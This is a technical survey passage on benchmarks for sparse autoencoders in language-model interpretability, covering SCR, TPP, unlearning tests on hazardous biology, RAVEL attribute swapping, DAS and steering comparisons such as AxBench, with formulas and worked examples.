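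SCR compares the first probe's accuracy at predicting profession before and after the ablation with that of an oracle, a probe trained directly on profession:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

If the biased probe starts at 0.60, the oracle reaches 0.95 and the ablated probe reaches 0.74, the score is 0.14/0.35 = 0.40, so the ablation has closed 40% of the gap. A negative score means the ablation made the probe worse at recognising professions.

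The test works only if the first probe has learned both signals. On balanced data, profession and gender have the same correct answer for half of the people, the male professors and female nurses. For the other half, any answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender. The probe's two accuracies can therefore add up to at most 1.5. Karvonen and colleagues' probes came close to this limit. The professor/nurse probe on Pythia-70M scored 0.72 on profession and 0.77 on gender, and the one on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.86 and 0.64.

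Because the Gemma probe relied mostly on profession, removing gender could not improve it much. The researchers therefore reversed the task, removing profession to improve the classification of gender, which rose to 0.83 with the best SAE. How much the probe relied on each concept also depended on its training, and with a large batch size it hardly learned gender at all. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) had a more serious version of this problem with images. It tested three vision models on photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water, but the models did not pick up the link with the background. There was no bias to remove, so the paper dropped SCR from its evaluation of vision models.

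A middling SCR score may occur because information about gender remains in latents that weren't removed, or because the removed latents also carried information about profession. Marks and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they reported accuracy on both gender and profession, but the SCR formula uses only one of these accuracies.

A high SCR score doesn't prove complete removal either, because a probe's answer depends only on which side of the threshold its output falls. Suppose that for a female professor, evidence about profession adds 1.0 to the probe's output in favour of "professor", and evidence about gender subtracts 1.5. The probe answers "nurse". Removing latents that account for 0.6 of that 1.5 leaves 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the answer becomes correct, although 60% of the gender signal is still there. If every biography were like this one, the dictionary would get the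 maximum SCR score.

SCR is also less useful in practice than SHIFT, because it needs gender labels to choose the latents and SHIFT does not. Someone who had both gender and profession labels for a varied set of biographies could train the oracle instead. Karvonen and colleagues said in 2024 that they wanted to turn erasure into a measure of SAE quality, not to improve on existing ways of erasing concepts. By that measure, SAEs had improved. In the original professor/nurse task, one TopK SAE at one layer raised accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for the 16 older SAEs that Marks and colleagues had used together.

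### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) requires only texts sorted into classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects and attorneys, whereas SCR requires pairs of concepts that can be correlated in the training data. The experimenter trains a separate binary probe for each class and finds the latents that contribute most to that probe. They then set one class's latents to zero and measure how much accuracy every probe loses.

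Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after the ablation of class i's latents. The drop is D_ij = A_j − A_ij, and

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

The first term is the damage to the intended probes and the second is the damage to the others. (The formula in SAEBench has A_ij − A_j in place of the drops. Taken literally, it would give good dictionaries negative scores, but the reported scores are positive.) Here is an invented example, in which each entry is a drop in accuracy:

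| Latents set to zero | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Architect | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Attorney | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

The intended drops average 0.30 and the other six average 0.04, so the score is the difference, 0.26. In the table, isolation fails between accountants and attorneys, which seem to share some latents, perhaps for offices or clients. Architects are well separated from both. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe left with no information still classifies about half of them correctly, so even a perfect dictionary would score a little under 0.5.

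TPP detects side effects only on the other classes in the set. If removing the attorney latents also ruined the model's representation of courtrooms or formal English, the score would not change. SCR has the same limitation because it is computed from one classifier, without running the rest of the language model.

### Unlearning hazardous biology

The unlearning test does run the whole model. Its aim is to make a chatbot unable to answer questions about dangerous biology while it still answers other questions. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, developed the procedure that SAEBench adopted. It compares two collections of text, one related to bioweapons and one from Wikipedia:

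1. Discard every latent that is active on more than a small share of the Wikipedia text (0.1% or 1%).
2. Of those that remain, keep the 10 or 20 that are active most often on the biology text.
3. Whenever one of these latents becomes active, replace its strength with a large negative number, between −25 and −200.
4. Test the model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

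The hazardous biology questions and the unrelated questions are all ones that the unmodified model answers correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which removes lucky guesses. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE. It discards any that bring accuracy on the unrelated questions down to 0.99 or less, and takes the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the rest. If one combination gives 0.80 on biology and 0.998 on the unrelated questions, a second gives 0.55 and 0.992, and a third gives 0.35 and 0.96, the result is 0.55, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

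Latents are set to negative values because setting them to zero did not work. Farrell and colleagues studied a latent in an earlier Gemma model that fired on text about evolution and natural selection, including a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the latent to zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. When they set it to about −20, the model gave a particular wrong answer with equal confidence, and its performance on unrelated questions did not change. The model could answer without the latent, so the latent was far from a complete representation of the concept. Setting it to a negative value added a large vector pointing away from the latent's direction, rather than removing knowledge.

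The latents may only be detecting biology, in which case any large disturbance would then spoil the answer. Farrell and colleagues tested this by letting the chosen latents decide when to intervene but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This worked much worse in Gemma-2-2B, so the original directions mattered there, but it worked just as well in the earlier Gemma model. A good unlearning score for that earlier model would therefore be some evidence of how well the latents detect biology, but little evidence that their directions represent it.

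Farrell and colleagues also compared SAEs with RMU, a method that retrains some of a model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. Intervening with SAEs could lower accuracy on hazardous biology as much as RMU did, but it reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions more. It did less damage than RMU to the prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the methods of intervening with them would have to change a great deal.

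Changing the intervention helped a lot. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) used an existing public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Its method chooses latents by their average squared activation rather than by how often they fire, and checks the whole prompt before intervening. If the share of tokens that activate any chosen latent is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, the method sets all the chosen latents to a negative value on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. With accuracy on unrelated questions at 99% or more, accuracy on hazardous biology fell to 29.6%, close to chance, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues.

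This is a strong result for SAEs as a tool, but much of the improvement in isolation comes from not intervening on unrelated prompts. The method spares history questions because it classifies them as not about biology, and clamping the latents there too might do a lot of harm. A linear probe could perform the same check on the prompt, and dense probes have generally been better detectors. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much the dictionary contributes beyond supplying the direction to push, though it does show that a poor unlearning score may be due to the intervention rule. Both versions leave the knowledge in the model's weights, so they protect only against users who cannot switch the intervention off.

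### Comparison with supervised erasure

People who have labels for a concept can remove it without a dictionary. A standard method, LEACE, uses the labels to calculate the smallest change to a set of vectors that removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict the concept. LEACE plays roughly the same role for removal as the dense probe does for detection.

*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) compared LEACE with methods that receive no labels. The aim was to remove a document's language or source from its embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole document, so that searches would match documents by meaning. One method trained an SAE on the embeddings, selected 32 latents, and gave LEACE the embeddings' positions along those latents' directions. A simpler one grouped the embeddings into clusters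 and gave LEACE the clusters as if they were labels. All the methods improved the average quality of matching. On a collection of Swiss legal texts in three languages, clustering did as well as LEACE with the true labels. A linear classifier could then identify the language with an AUC of only 0.577, and 96.9% of searches found the matching document among the first ten results.

They concluded that more complicated methods, including the SAE, do not necessarily beat simple ones that change the vectors by a similar amount. This is only modest evidence against SAEs in language models, since the collections contained between 856 and 9,933 documents, whereas SAEBench trained its SAEs on 500 million tokens. They also found that nonlinear classifiers could sometimes recover much of the removed information even when linear ones did little better than chance. This finding matters more for SCR and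 TPP because both metrics use linear probes, so a concept that appears to be gone may still be available to the network's later layers, which are nonlinear.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested SAEs on a language model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Its own method builds features from combinations of those vectors. In one comparison, SAEs yielded latents for only four of eight concepts, and removing those latents erased much less than the paper's method did. With an SAE trained on Llama's embeddings, the researchers found three or four latents each for Harry Potter and baseball, but removing them at any strength left the model's accuracy on those subjects unchanged. People could recognise the concepts in these latents, but the latents did not capture the concepts completely.

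Supervised erasure also has trouble with isolation. A model may rely on gender stereotypes, such as linking "nurse" to women, or on facts about gender, such as "waitress" meaning a woman. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) found that LEACE greatly reduced a model's reliance on both. A newer method, SPLICE, reduced reliance on the stereotypes and preserved or strengthened reliance on the facts. LEACE is therefore a strong baseline for completeness, but a dictionary that kept the two uses of gender in separate latents could in principle beat it on isolation.

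### How many latents a concept may occupy

All these tests except SHIFT, where a person decides, limit how many latents the experimenter may remove. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues raised the limit until the SAEs' scores differed significantly. They found that larger models needed a higher limit, and wrote that there is no clear optimal number of latents for a good SAE to have per concept. SAEBench mainly reports results for a limit of 20, because a person could reasonably inspect that many latents. The ranking of SAE designs stayed much the same for limits between 5 and 50 but changed at 500.

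The choice has a large effect on the scores. Chanin, whose audit advises against using either metric to compare SAEs, measured both on one SAE with about 65,000 latents:

| Latents set to zero | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.263 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.345 |

SCR levels off at about 50 latents, and in a smaller SAE for the same layer it fell from 0.410 at 50 to 0.302 at 500. Past some point, ablating more latents probably removes more of the wanted concept than of the unwanted one. TPP is still rising at 500 latents, probably because it requires enough damage to make a working probe fail, whereas SCR can rise when a signal is weakened until another outweighs it. A few dozen latents therefore hold most of what this SAE can remove when judged by SCR, but very little of a profession when judged by TPP.

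A fixed limit on the number of latents removed also tends to favour small dictionaries. SCR scores fell as the dictionary grew in most designs, although they generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number removed from 5 to 500, so it may not be only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that large dictionaries split concepts across several latents or absorb them into more specific ones.

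As with "is the letter L", splitting is a defect only if the network represents the concept as a single feature. A network might represent pronouns, first names and words such as "actress" separately, so a correct dictionary could need several latents to remove gender. Limiting the number of latents removed makes sense when someone has to inspect each one before deleting it, as in SHIFT. But anyone who only wants an unbiased classifier can remove 500 latents as easily as 20, and can choose the number by checking accuracy on a separate set of balanced biographies.

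## Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Ablation deletes a concept. Replacing one value of a concept with another is a harder test, because the network has to use the new value while everything else stays the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this kind of replacement. It tests, for example, whether an intervention can make a language model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still outputting French as the language spoken there. If a dictionary keeps country and language in separate latents, changing only the country latents should be enough.

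### How RAVEL works

RAVEL covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has a fixed set of attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Some prompts, such as "Paris is in the continent of", are meant to be completed with an attribute, and others are Wikipedia sentences that only mention the entity. Researchers keep the entities and prompts on which the model is usually right, since they can't study how it stores a fact it hasn't learned.

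The test exchanges values between two entities, in what is called an interchange intervention:

1. Run the model on a text about Tokyo and record the activation at the last token of the city's name, at one layer.
2. Run the model on a prompt about Paris. At the same layer, replace the part of the activation that supposedly represents the country with the same part of Tokyo's activation.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

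With an SAE, the "part" is a set of latents. Let m contain a 1 for each latent to copy and a 0 for every other latent, and let ⊙ mean multiplication entry by entry. The edited activation is then

$$h' = (1-m)\odot h_{\text{Paris}} + m \odot h_{\text{Tokyo}} \qquad\qquad x' = W_D h' + b_D$$

Here is an invented example with four latents:

| Latent | Paris | Tokyo | Copied? | Edited Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
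| France | 3.0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 2.5 | yes | 2.5 |
| French language | 2.0 | 0 | no | 2.0 |
| Large city | 1.5 | 1.8 | no | 1.5 |

If the dictionary had a single latent for both France and the French language, no choice of m would change only the country. Copying that latent would also remove the language, and not copying it would leave Paris's country as France.

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the answer stays the same, computed for each attribute and then averaged. The disentanglement score is the mean of the two. Suppose copying the country latents changes 60% of the answers about countries to the other entity's country, while 90% of the answers about language and 70% of those about continents stay the same.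 The cause score is then 0.60, the isolation score is (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80, and the disentanglement score is 0.70.

An intervention that changes nothing has an isolation score of about 1 and a cause score of about 0, so its overall score is about 0.5. Replacing the whole activation also scores at most about 0.5 if it changes every attribute. A score of 0.70 is therefore only about 0.2 higher than the score for changing nothing.

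The isolation score also assumes that the attributes should be independent. Japan is in Asia, so if an edit changes a city's country to Japan, a model that infers the continent from the country should also give Asia as the continent. RAVEL would count the new continent as a failure of isolation, even if the edit had changed exactly the right unit.

### The original comparison on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. The strongest were versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn a subspace, a small set of perpendicular directions, for each attribute. If the rows of W are k such directions of length one, the intervention is

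$$x' = x_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,(x_{\text{Tokyo}} - x_{\text{Paris}})$$

This replaces Paris's position along those k directions with Tokyo's and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. Training adjusts W, but not the language model, until the model gives the desired answer, "Japan". Plain DAS trains W only to produce the desired answer (cause), while multi-task DAS (MDAS) also trains it to keep the other answers the same.

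The table gives the disentanglement scores as percentages, averaged over the five entity types. Some tests used entities absent from training, and others used entities from training in new prompts.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe trained to erase the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
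| Mask over raw entries of the activation | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same mask, trained for isolation too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

On average, the SAE did about as well as an intervention that does nothing, but it failed in different ways for country and language. On new cities, its country latents changed the country 70.0% of the time but left other attributes intact only 40.4% of the time. Its language latents left other attributes intact 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5.0% of the time. MDAS changed the country 65.6% of the time and left other attributes intact 82.7% of the time. For language, its figures were 51.7% and 86.4%.

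The selection procedure may explain part of the SAE's poor result. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the latents and kept the latents with large weights. A latent can predict a city's language even if later layers don't use it to answer questions about that language. The SAE and its training set were also small by later standards, with 16,384 latents and 100,000 sentences per entity type. And the intervention passes the activation through the SAE, so reconstruction errors can cause wrong answers regardless of which latents are copied.

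Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with any method. All five supervised methods in the analysis had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model. The example of Paris in Japan is therefore one of the harder cases in the benchmark, and even a correct dictionary might fail it. Huang and colleagues say there is no guarantee that any method can get perfect scores for both cause and isolation.

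### Four public SAEs for GPT-2 small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) improved the selection of latents by training a binary mask on the interchange intervention itself. Each latent gets a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its value is copied from the other city. Training adjusts these numbers to produce the right answers and gradually forces each one to 0 or 1.

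They compared four SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a basic one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained both of its SAEs to preserve the language model's output, and one of them to preserve activations at later layers as well. The baseline was the same mask on the raw entries of the activation, which the paper calls neurons, and the skyline was DAS. These are the results at layer 5 when the aim was to change a city's country and keep its continent:

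| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Knowledge after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 98% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Raw entries | 97% | 49% | 73% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 88% | 53% | 70% | 88% |
| Bloom SAE | 79% | 48% | 64% | 77% |
| Apollo SAE (output and later layers) | 66% | 22% | 44% | 84% |
| Apollo SAE (output only) | 66% | 22% | 44% | 83% |

The last column shows how often the model still answered correctly when the SAE rebuilt the activation without any intervention. Some of the SAEs' disadvantage therefore comes from damage done by the rebuilding rather than from how they separate concepts. Only the OpenAI SAE performed about as well as the raw entries across layers.

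Chaudhary and Geiger concluded from the high DAS score that GPT-2 small has separate subspaces for country and continent, and that an SAE could in principle match that score. Their data provide only limited support for this. GPT-2 small gave the correct country and continent for just 40 cities with single-token names. The researchers paired every city with every city, including itself, and split the resulting 1,600 pairs at random, so the same cities appeared in training and testing. With 40 cities and 768 dimensions, a trained subspace could fit those cities without representing countries in general.

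Huang and colleagues' linear probe on Llama2-7B predicted the latitude of familiar cities in new prompts with an accuracy of 1.00, but its accuracy on new cities was only 0.18.

The pairing also raises the baseline, because when both cities are on the same continent, an intervention meant to change the continent counts as a success even if it changes nothing. The mask over raw entries at layer 1 copied only 12% of the entries for this task and produced the right continent 48% of the time, perhaps mostly on such pairs.

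### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues adopted the trained mask and optimised it for cause and isolation together. They used cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. They trained the mask on 7,000 examples, half for each goal, and tested it on 3,000 others. Unlike in SCR and TPP, they did not add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, because doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02. One likely reason is that the error still contains traces of the original city.

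They trained MDAS and a mask together as a skyline, which reached 0.87. Chanin measured 0.706 for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.717 for one SAE design, both at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If doing nothing scores 0.5, these SAEs close 55% to 60% of the gap between doing nothing and the skyline. But the skyline method had more adjustable parameters and trained for 10 passes through the data instead of 2, so the dictionaries don't account for all of the remaining gap.

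Matryoshka SAEs scored best at the usual levels of sparsity, but scores were higher at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code combines several concepts in each active latent, which would make the concepts harder to change separately.

The combined score is very repeatable. When Chanin evaluated one SAE five times with different random seeds, the combined score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the cause score. The isolation score must have fallen by almost the same amount whenever the cause score rose, so the runs reached different compromises between the two goals with nearly the same total. Someone who mainly needs the edit to work, or mainly needs it to leave other attributes unchanged, can't rely on the total alone. Repeatability also doesn't show that the score tracks the true units. Chanin could not check this on artificial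 data, because RAVEL requires a real language model.

### How much of the score belongs to the mask

The mask has one adjustable number per latent, so with a large dictionary, about 65,000 numbers must be fitted on 7,000 examples. There is also no fixed limit on how many latents the mask can select. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used SAEBench's procedure to find the latents for a city's country in three SAEs of this size. The mask selected 2,828 latents in a TopK SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in a basic ReLU SAE, or between 4% and 20% of each dictionary.

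By comparison, SAEBench mainly reports SCR for 20 latents. Many of the selected latents probably do little, since only 1,167 of the 2,828 in the TopK SAE were active in at least eight of the contexts tested. Even so, a good score under this procedure means only that some large subset of latents can transfer the country from one city to another with limited side effects. The dictionary may not have a "country" latent, or even a small group of them.

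A mask with no limit on how many latents it selects can also make up for faults in a dictionary. If a specific latent has absorbed part of a general one, the mask can select both. This may be why *C²R* (2026) found that a new training constraint reduced feature absorption but left RAVEL scores about the same as those of an ordinary SAE.

The best way to divide the credit is to train the same kind of mask on different units. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, did this with RAVEL's cities. Their accuracy measure gives equal weight to prompts where the answer should change and prompts where it should not. The table shows percentages for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers:

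| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Mask over raw entries | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| Mask over principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| Replace the whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 |

For continent and language, a mask over raw entries gives a large part of the improvement over replacing everything, and the SAE adds nothing to it. For country, the SAE did no better than replacing everything. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE also scored below the raw entries on all three attributes, though it did slightly better than replacing everything on country (50% against 47%). At each method's best layer in Gemma, the SAE scored one point above the raw entries on continent and language but nine points below them on country.

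We can therefore learn little about a dictionary from its absolute score, because raw entries can match it with the same mask. Differences between dictionaries are more informative, since the selection procedure is the same for all of them. In GPT-2 small, for example, the mask worked much better with OpenAI's latents than with Apollo's. But these comparisons have limits too, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts had RAVEL scores competitive with those of fully trained ones.

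For someone who only wants to edit one attribute, it doesn't matter which part of the method is responsible for the result. But training the mask requires labelled pairs of entities, and anyone who has those can train DAS instead. The SAEs tested so far are inadequate for this user by the standard of task-relative adequacy, unless inspecting the latents is useful in itself. Inspecting thousands of them is hardly practical.

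### When a search may create what it finds

DAS can serve as a skyline only if it finds structure that the model already has. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised doubts about this in *HyperDAS*, which presents a stronger version of the method. HyperDAS trains a second neural network to choose which tokens to edit and which subspace to exchange, given a description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on both prompts. On Llama3-8B it averaged 84.7% over the five entity types, compared with 76.0% for MDAS.

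The researchers worried that such a powerful method might inject new information into the model instead of interpreting it. The second network could detect whether the prompt is about the attribute to be changed, then edit a token that affects the answer if it is and edit nothing if it isn't. The cause and isolation scores would both be high, even if the model stored all of a city's attributes inseparably. To prevent this, the researchers hid from the second network which attribute the prompt is about.

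Another problem is that the method can blend the activations of several tokens during training instead of selecting one. Three versions trained with different penalties on blending all scored about 94% on occupations when the test allowed blending. When each edited token had to take its values from exactly one other token, the version with the largest penalty failed completely and the version with no penalty did poorly. A high score with blending allowed therefore did not guarantee that the method had located the attribute.

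A third result, which is harder to explain away, is that the best version of HyperDAS can read and write a concept in different places. For city names of three tokens, it usually read from the last token and wrote to the one before it. Sun and colleagues reasoned that if a concept has a location, reading and writing should both happen there. A version that had to treat both prompts alike averaged 76.9%, barely above MDAS. Most of the drop from the best version came from verbs. On cities, the symmetric version scored slightly higher, at 83.9% against 82.4%. The evidence that HyperDAS finds real structure is therefore better for cities than for verbs.

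Later methods have made the problem more pressing. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that two extensions of DAS that use nonlinear functions raised accuracy on the country attribute in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70%. They warn that methods this flexible may learn the concept themselves rather than find it in the model, and call for more controls.

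*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the function that translates activations into concepts can be arbitrarily complex. Passing an interchange test then shows nothing about how the network works unless we also assume something about how networks encode information, such as that they encode concepts as linear directions.

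SAE masks are much less exposed to this problem because the latents are already fixed, and the mask only selects which ones to copy. DAS is also restricted to linear subspaces, but it can use any directions, including ones that happen to produce the right answers but that the model doesn't normally use. Its higher score is therefore a reasonable target for editing, but weaker evidence that a correct dictionary would score 0.87.

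## Steering a model's output

Steering, a looser kind of edit than those in RAVEL, pushes a model to bring a concept into whatever it writes. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic steered its chatbot Claude with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Open-ended text has no single correct version, so experimenters usually need a person or another language model to judge whether steering has worked.

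### Adding a vector and clamping a latent

To steer with latent i, an experimenter can add a multiple of its direction d_i to the activation at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here m_i is the greatest strength the latent reaches in a large sample of text, and α is the steering factor, which the experimenter chooses.

Clamping instead fixes the latent's strength at αm_i, whatever it was before. If the experimenter also adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, everything except the chosen latent stays the same, and the result is

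$$x' = x + \left(\alpha\, m_i - f_i(x)\right) d_i$$

Suppose m_i is 10 and α is 0.8, so the target is 8. On a token where the latent is inactive, both methods add 8d_i. On a token where its strength is 6, adding brings the total to 14, while clamping adds only 2d_i. If the strength is 10, clamping subtracts 2d_i. Adding requires only a direction, so it can also be used with directions that don't come from an SAE.

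A small steering factor may have no visible effect, and a large one can make the model output one word over and over. Experimenters therefore try a range of factors and keep the best.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several supervised methods. It used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and two layers of each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatic descriptions of the latents in public SAEs. Each concept was one of these descriptions, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", so it came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

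The supervised methods needed examples, so for each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated 72 responses that contained the concept, and Gemma generated 72 ordinary responses as negatives. The detection test used new texts, including harder negatives in which a word related to the concept had a different meaning.

For steering, the researchers gave the model ten instructions per concept and tried 14 steering factors. GPT-4o-mini then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it incorporated the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I), and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

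$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a response scores 0 if it answers perfectly but ignores the concept, or if it repeats the concept but ignores the instruction. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering factor and reported the score on the other five.

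The main competitors were these:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and this goes before the instruction.
- **Finetuning.** The model trains further on the responses that contain the concept. Full finetuning adjusts all of its weights, LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations.
- **Difference in means.** The steering direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.
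- **ReFT-r1.** This method, which the paper introduces, learns one direction w per concept. During training it measures how far each token's activation points along w, averages the k largest values, and adds that multiple of w to the activations. Training adjusts w until the model is more likely to produce the responses that contain the concept. A penalty on the remaining values pushes w to detect the concept as well as produce it.

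The table gives averages over the four layers. The last column shows how often a method beat the SAE on the same concept, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning (2B model, 20 concepts per layer) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
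| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

Steering with SAE latents mostly failed. Its average score of 0.165 is what a method would get if 11% of its responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Prompting's average rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. ReFT-r1 is still a cheap alternative for anyone who knows in advance which concept they want, because the training examples cost less than one cent per concept.

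The detection half is a weaker test of what a method finds in the activations. A classifier that only counts words did nearly as well as the best methods, so the synthetic texts must have contained obvious clues. The SAE scored low mostly because its latents were chosen by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the latent that best separated the labelled examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same dictionary.

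### Why a good detector can steer badly

Choosing a better detector did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes had near-perfect detection but a steering score of only 0.098.

For example, suppose a concept adds the vector (1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated property adds varying amounts of (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because the unrelated property cancels out. But (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so steering along the probe's direction adds the concept and also pushes the unrelated property below its normal level.

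SAEs are partly protected from this because they detect with the encoder's weights and steer with the decoder's direction, so their poor steering needs another explanation. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions of latents, which often name individual words and miss more abstract concepts. If a description is wrong, the supervised methods still learn the concept it names, but the SAE steers with a latent for something else.

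Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also found inaccurate labels. One latent labeled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans and coffee beans, so strengthening it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time.

### Control compared with prompting

Bhalla and colleagues used an easier test than AxBench. They chose ten simple topics, including chess, yoga, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". Steering counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated with those of human raters at between 0.71 and 0.94.

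They compared SAEs, probes and other steering vectors with the logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the matrix that the network uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. To steer the model, they raised the score for "yoga" and converted the scores back into an activation. This method requires no training, and on the simple topics it generally beat the SAEs, reaching a success rate of about 50% before coherence fell by more than one point.

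Asking the model to talk about the topic balanced success and coherence better than any of the methods did. Prompting also generally worked better on three more complex targets: religious language, gendered language and answering in French. SAEs and most other methods often caused repetition or nonsense on these targets, and one steered response included the claim that "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim".

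The comparison put SAEs at somewhat of a disadvantage, because reconstruction errors may have caused some of the incoherence, as in the original RAVEL test. But reconstruction errors can't explain why probes and steering vectors, which edit the original activation, also did worse than prompting.

The SAE latents tested here are therefore inadequate, under task-relative adequacy, for making a chat model mention a given topic. But prompting is not always possible. Bhalla and colleagues could not use it with GPT-2 small, which was not trained to follow instructions. The aim may also be to suppress something. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tilde Research in which no other method gave a better trade-off than SAEs for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code.

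### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Descriptions of latents usually come from the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that these texts are the wrong evidence for choosing which latents to steer with, because a latent can respond to a word without making the model produce it. One latent in Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately hardly changed the text, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer promotes the word "hair", and steering with it at a suitable factor led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

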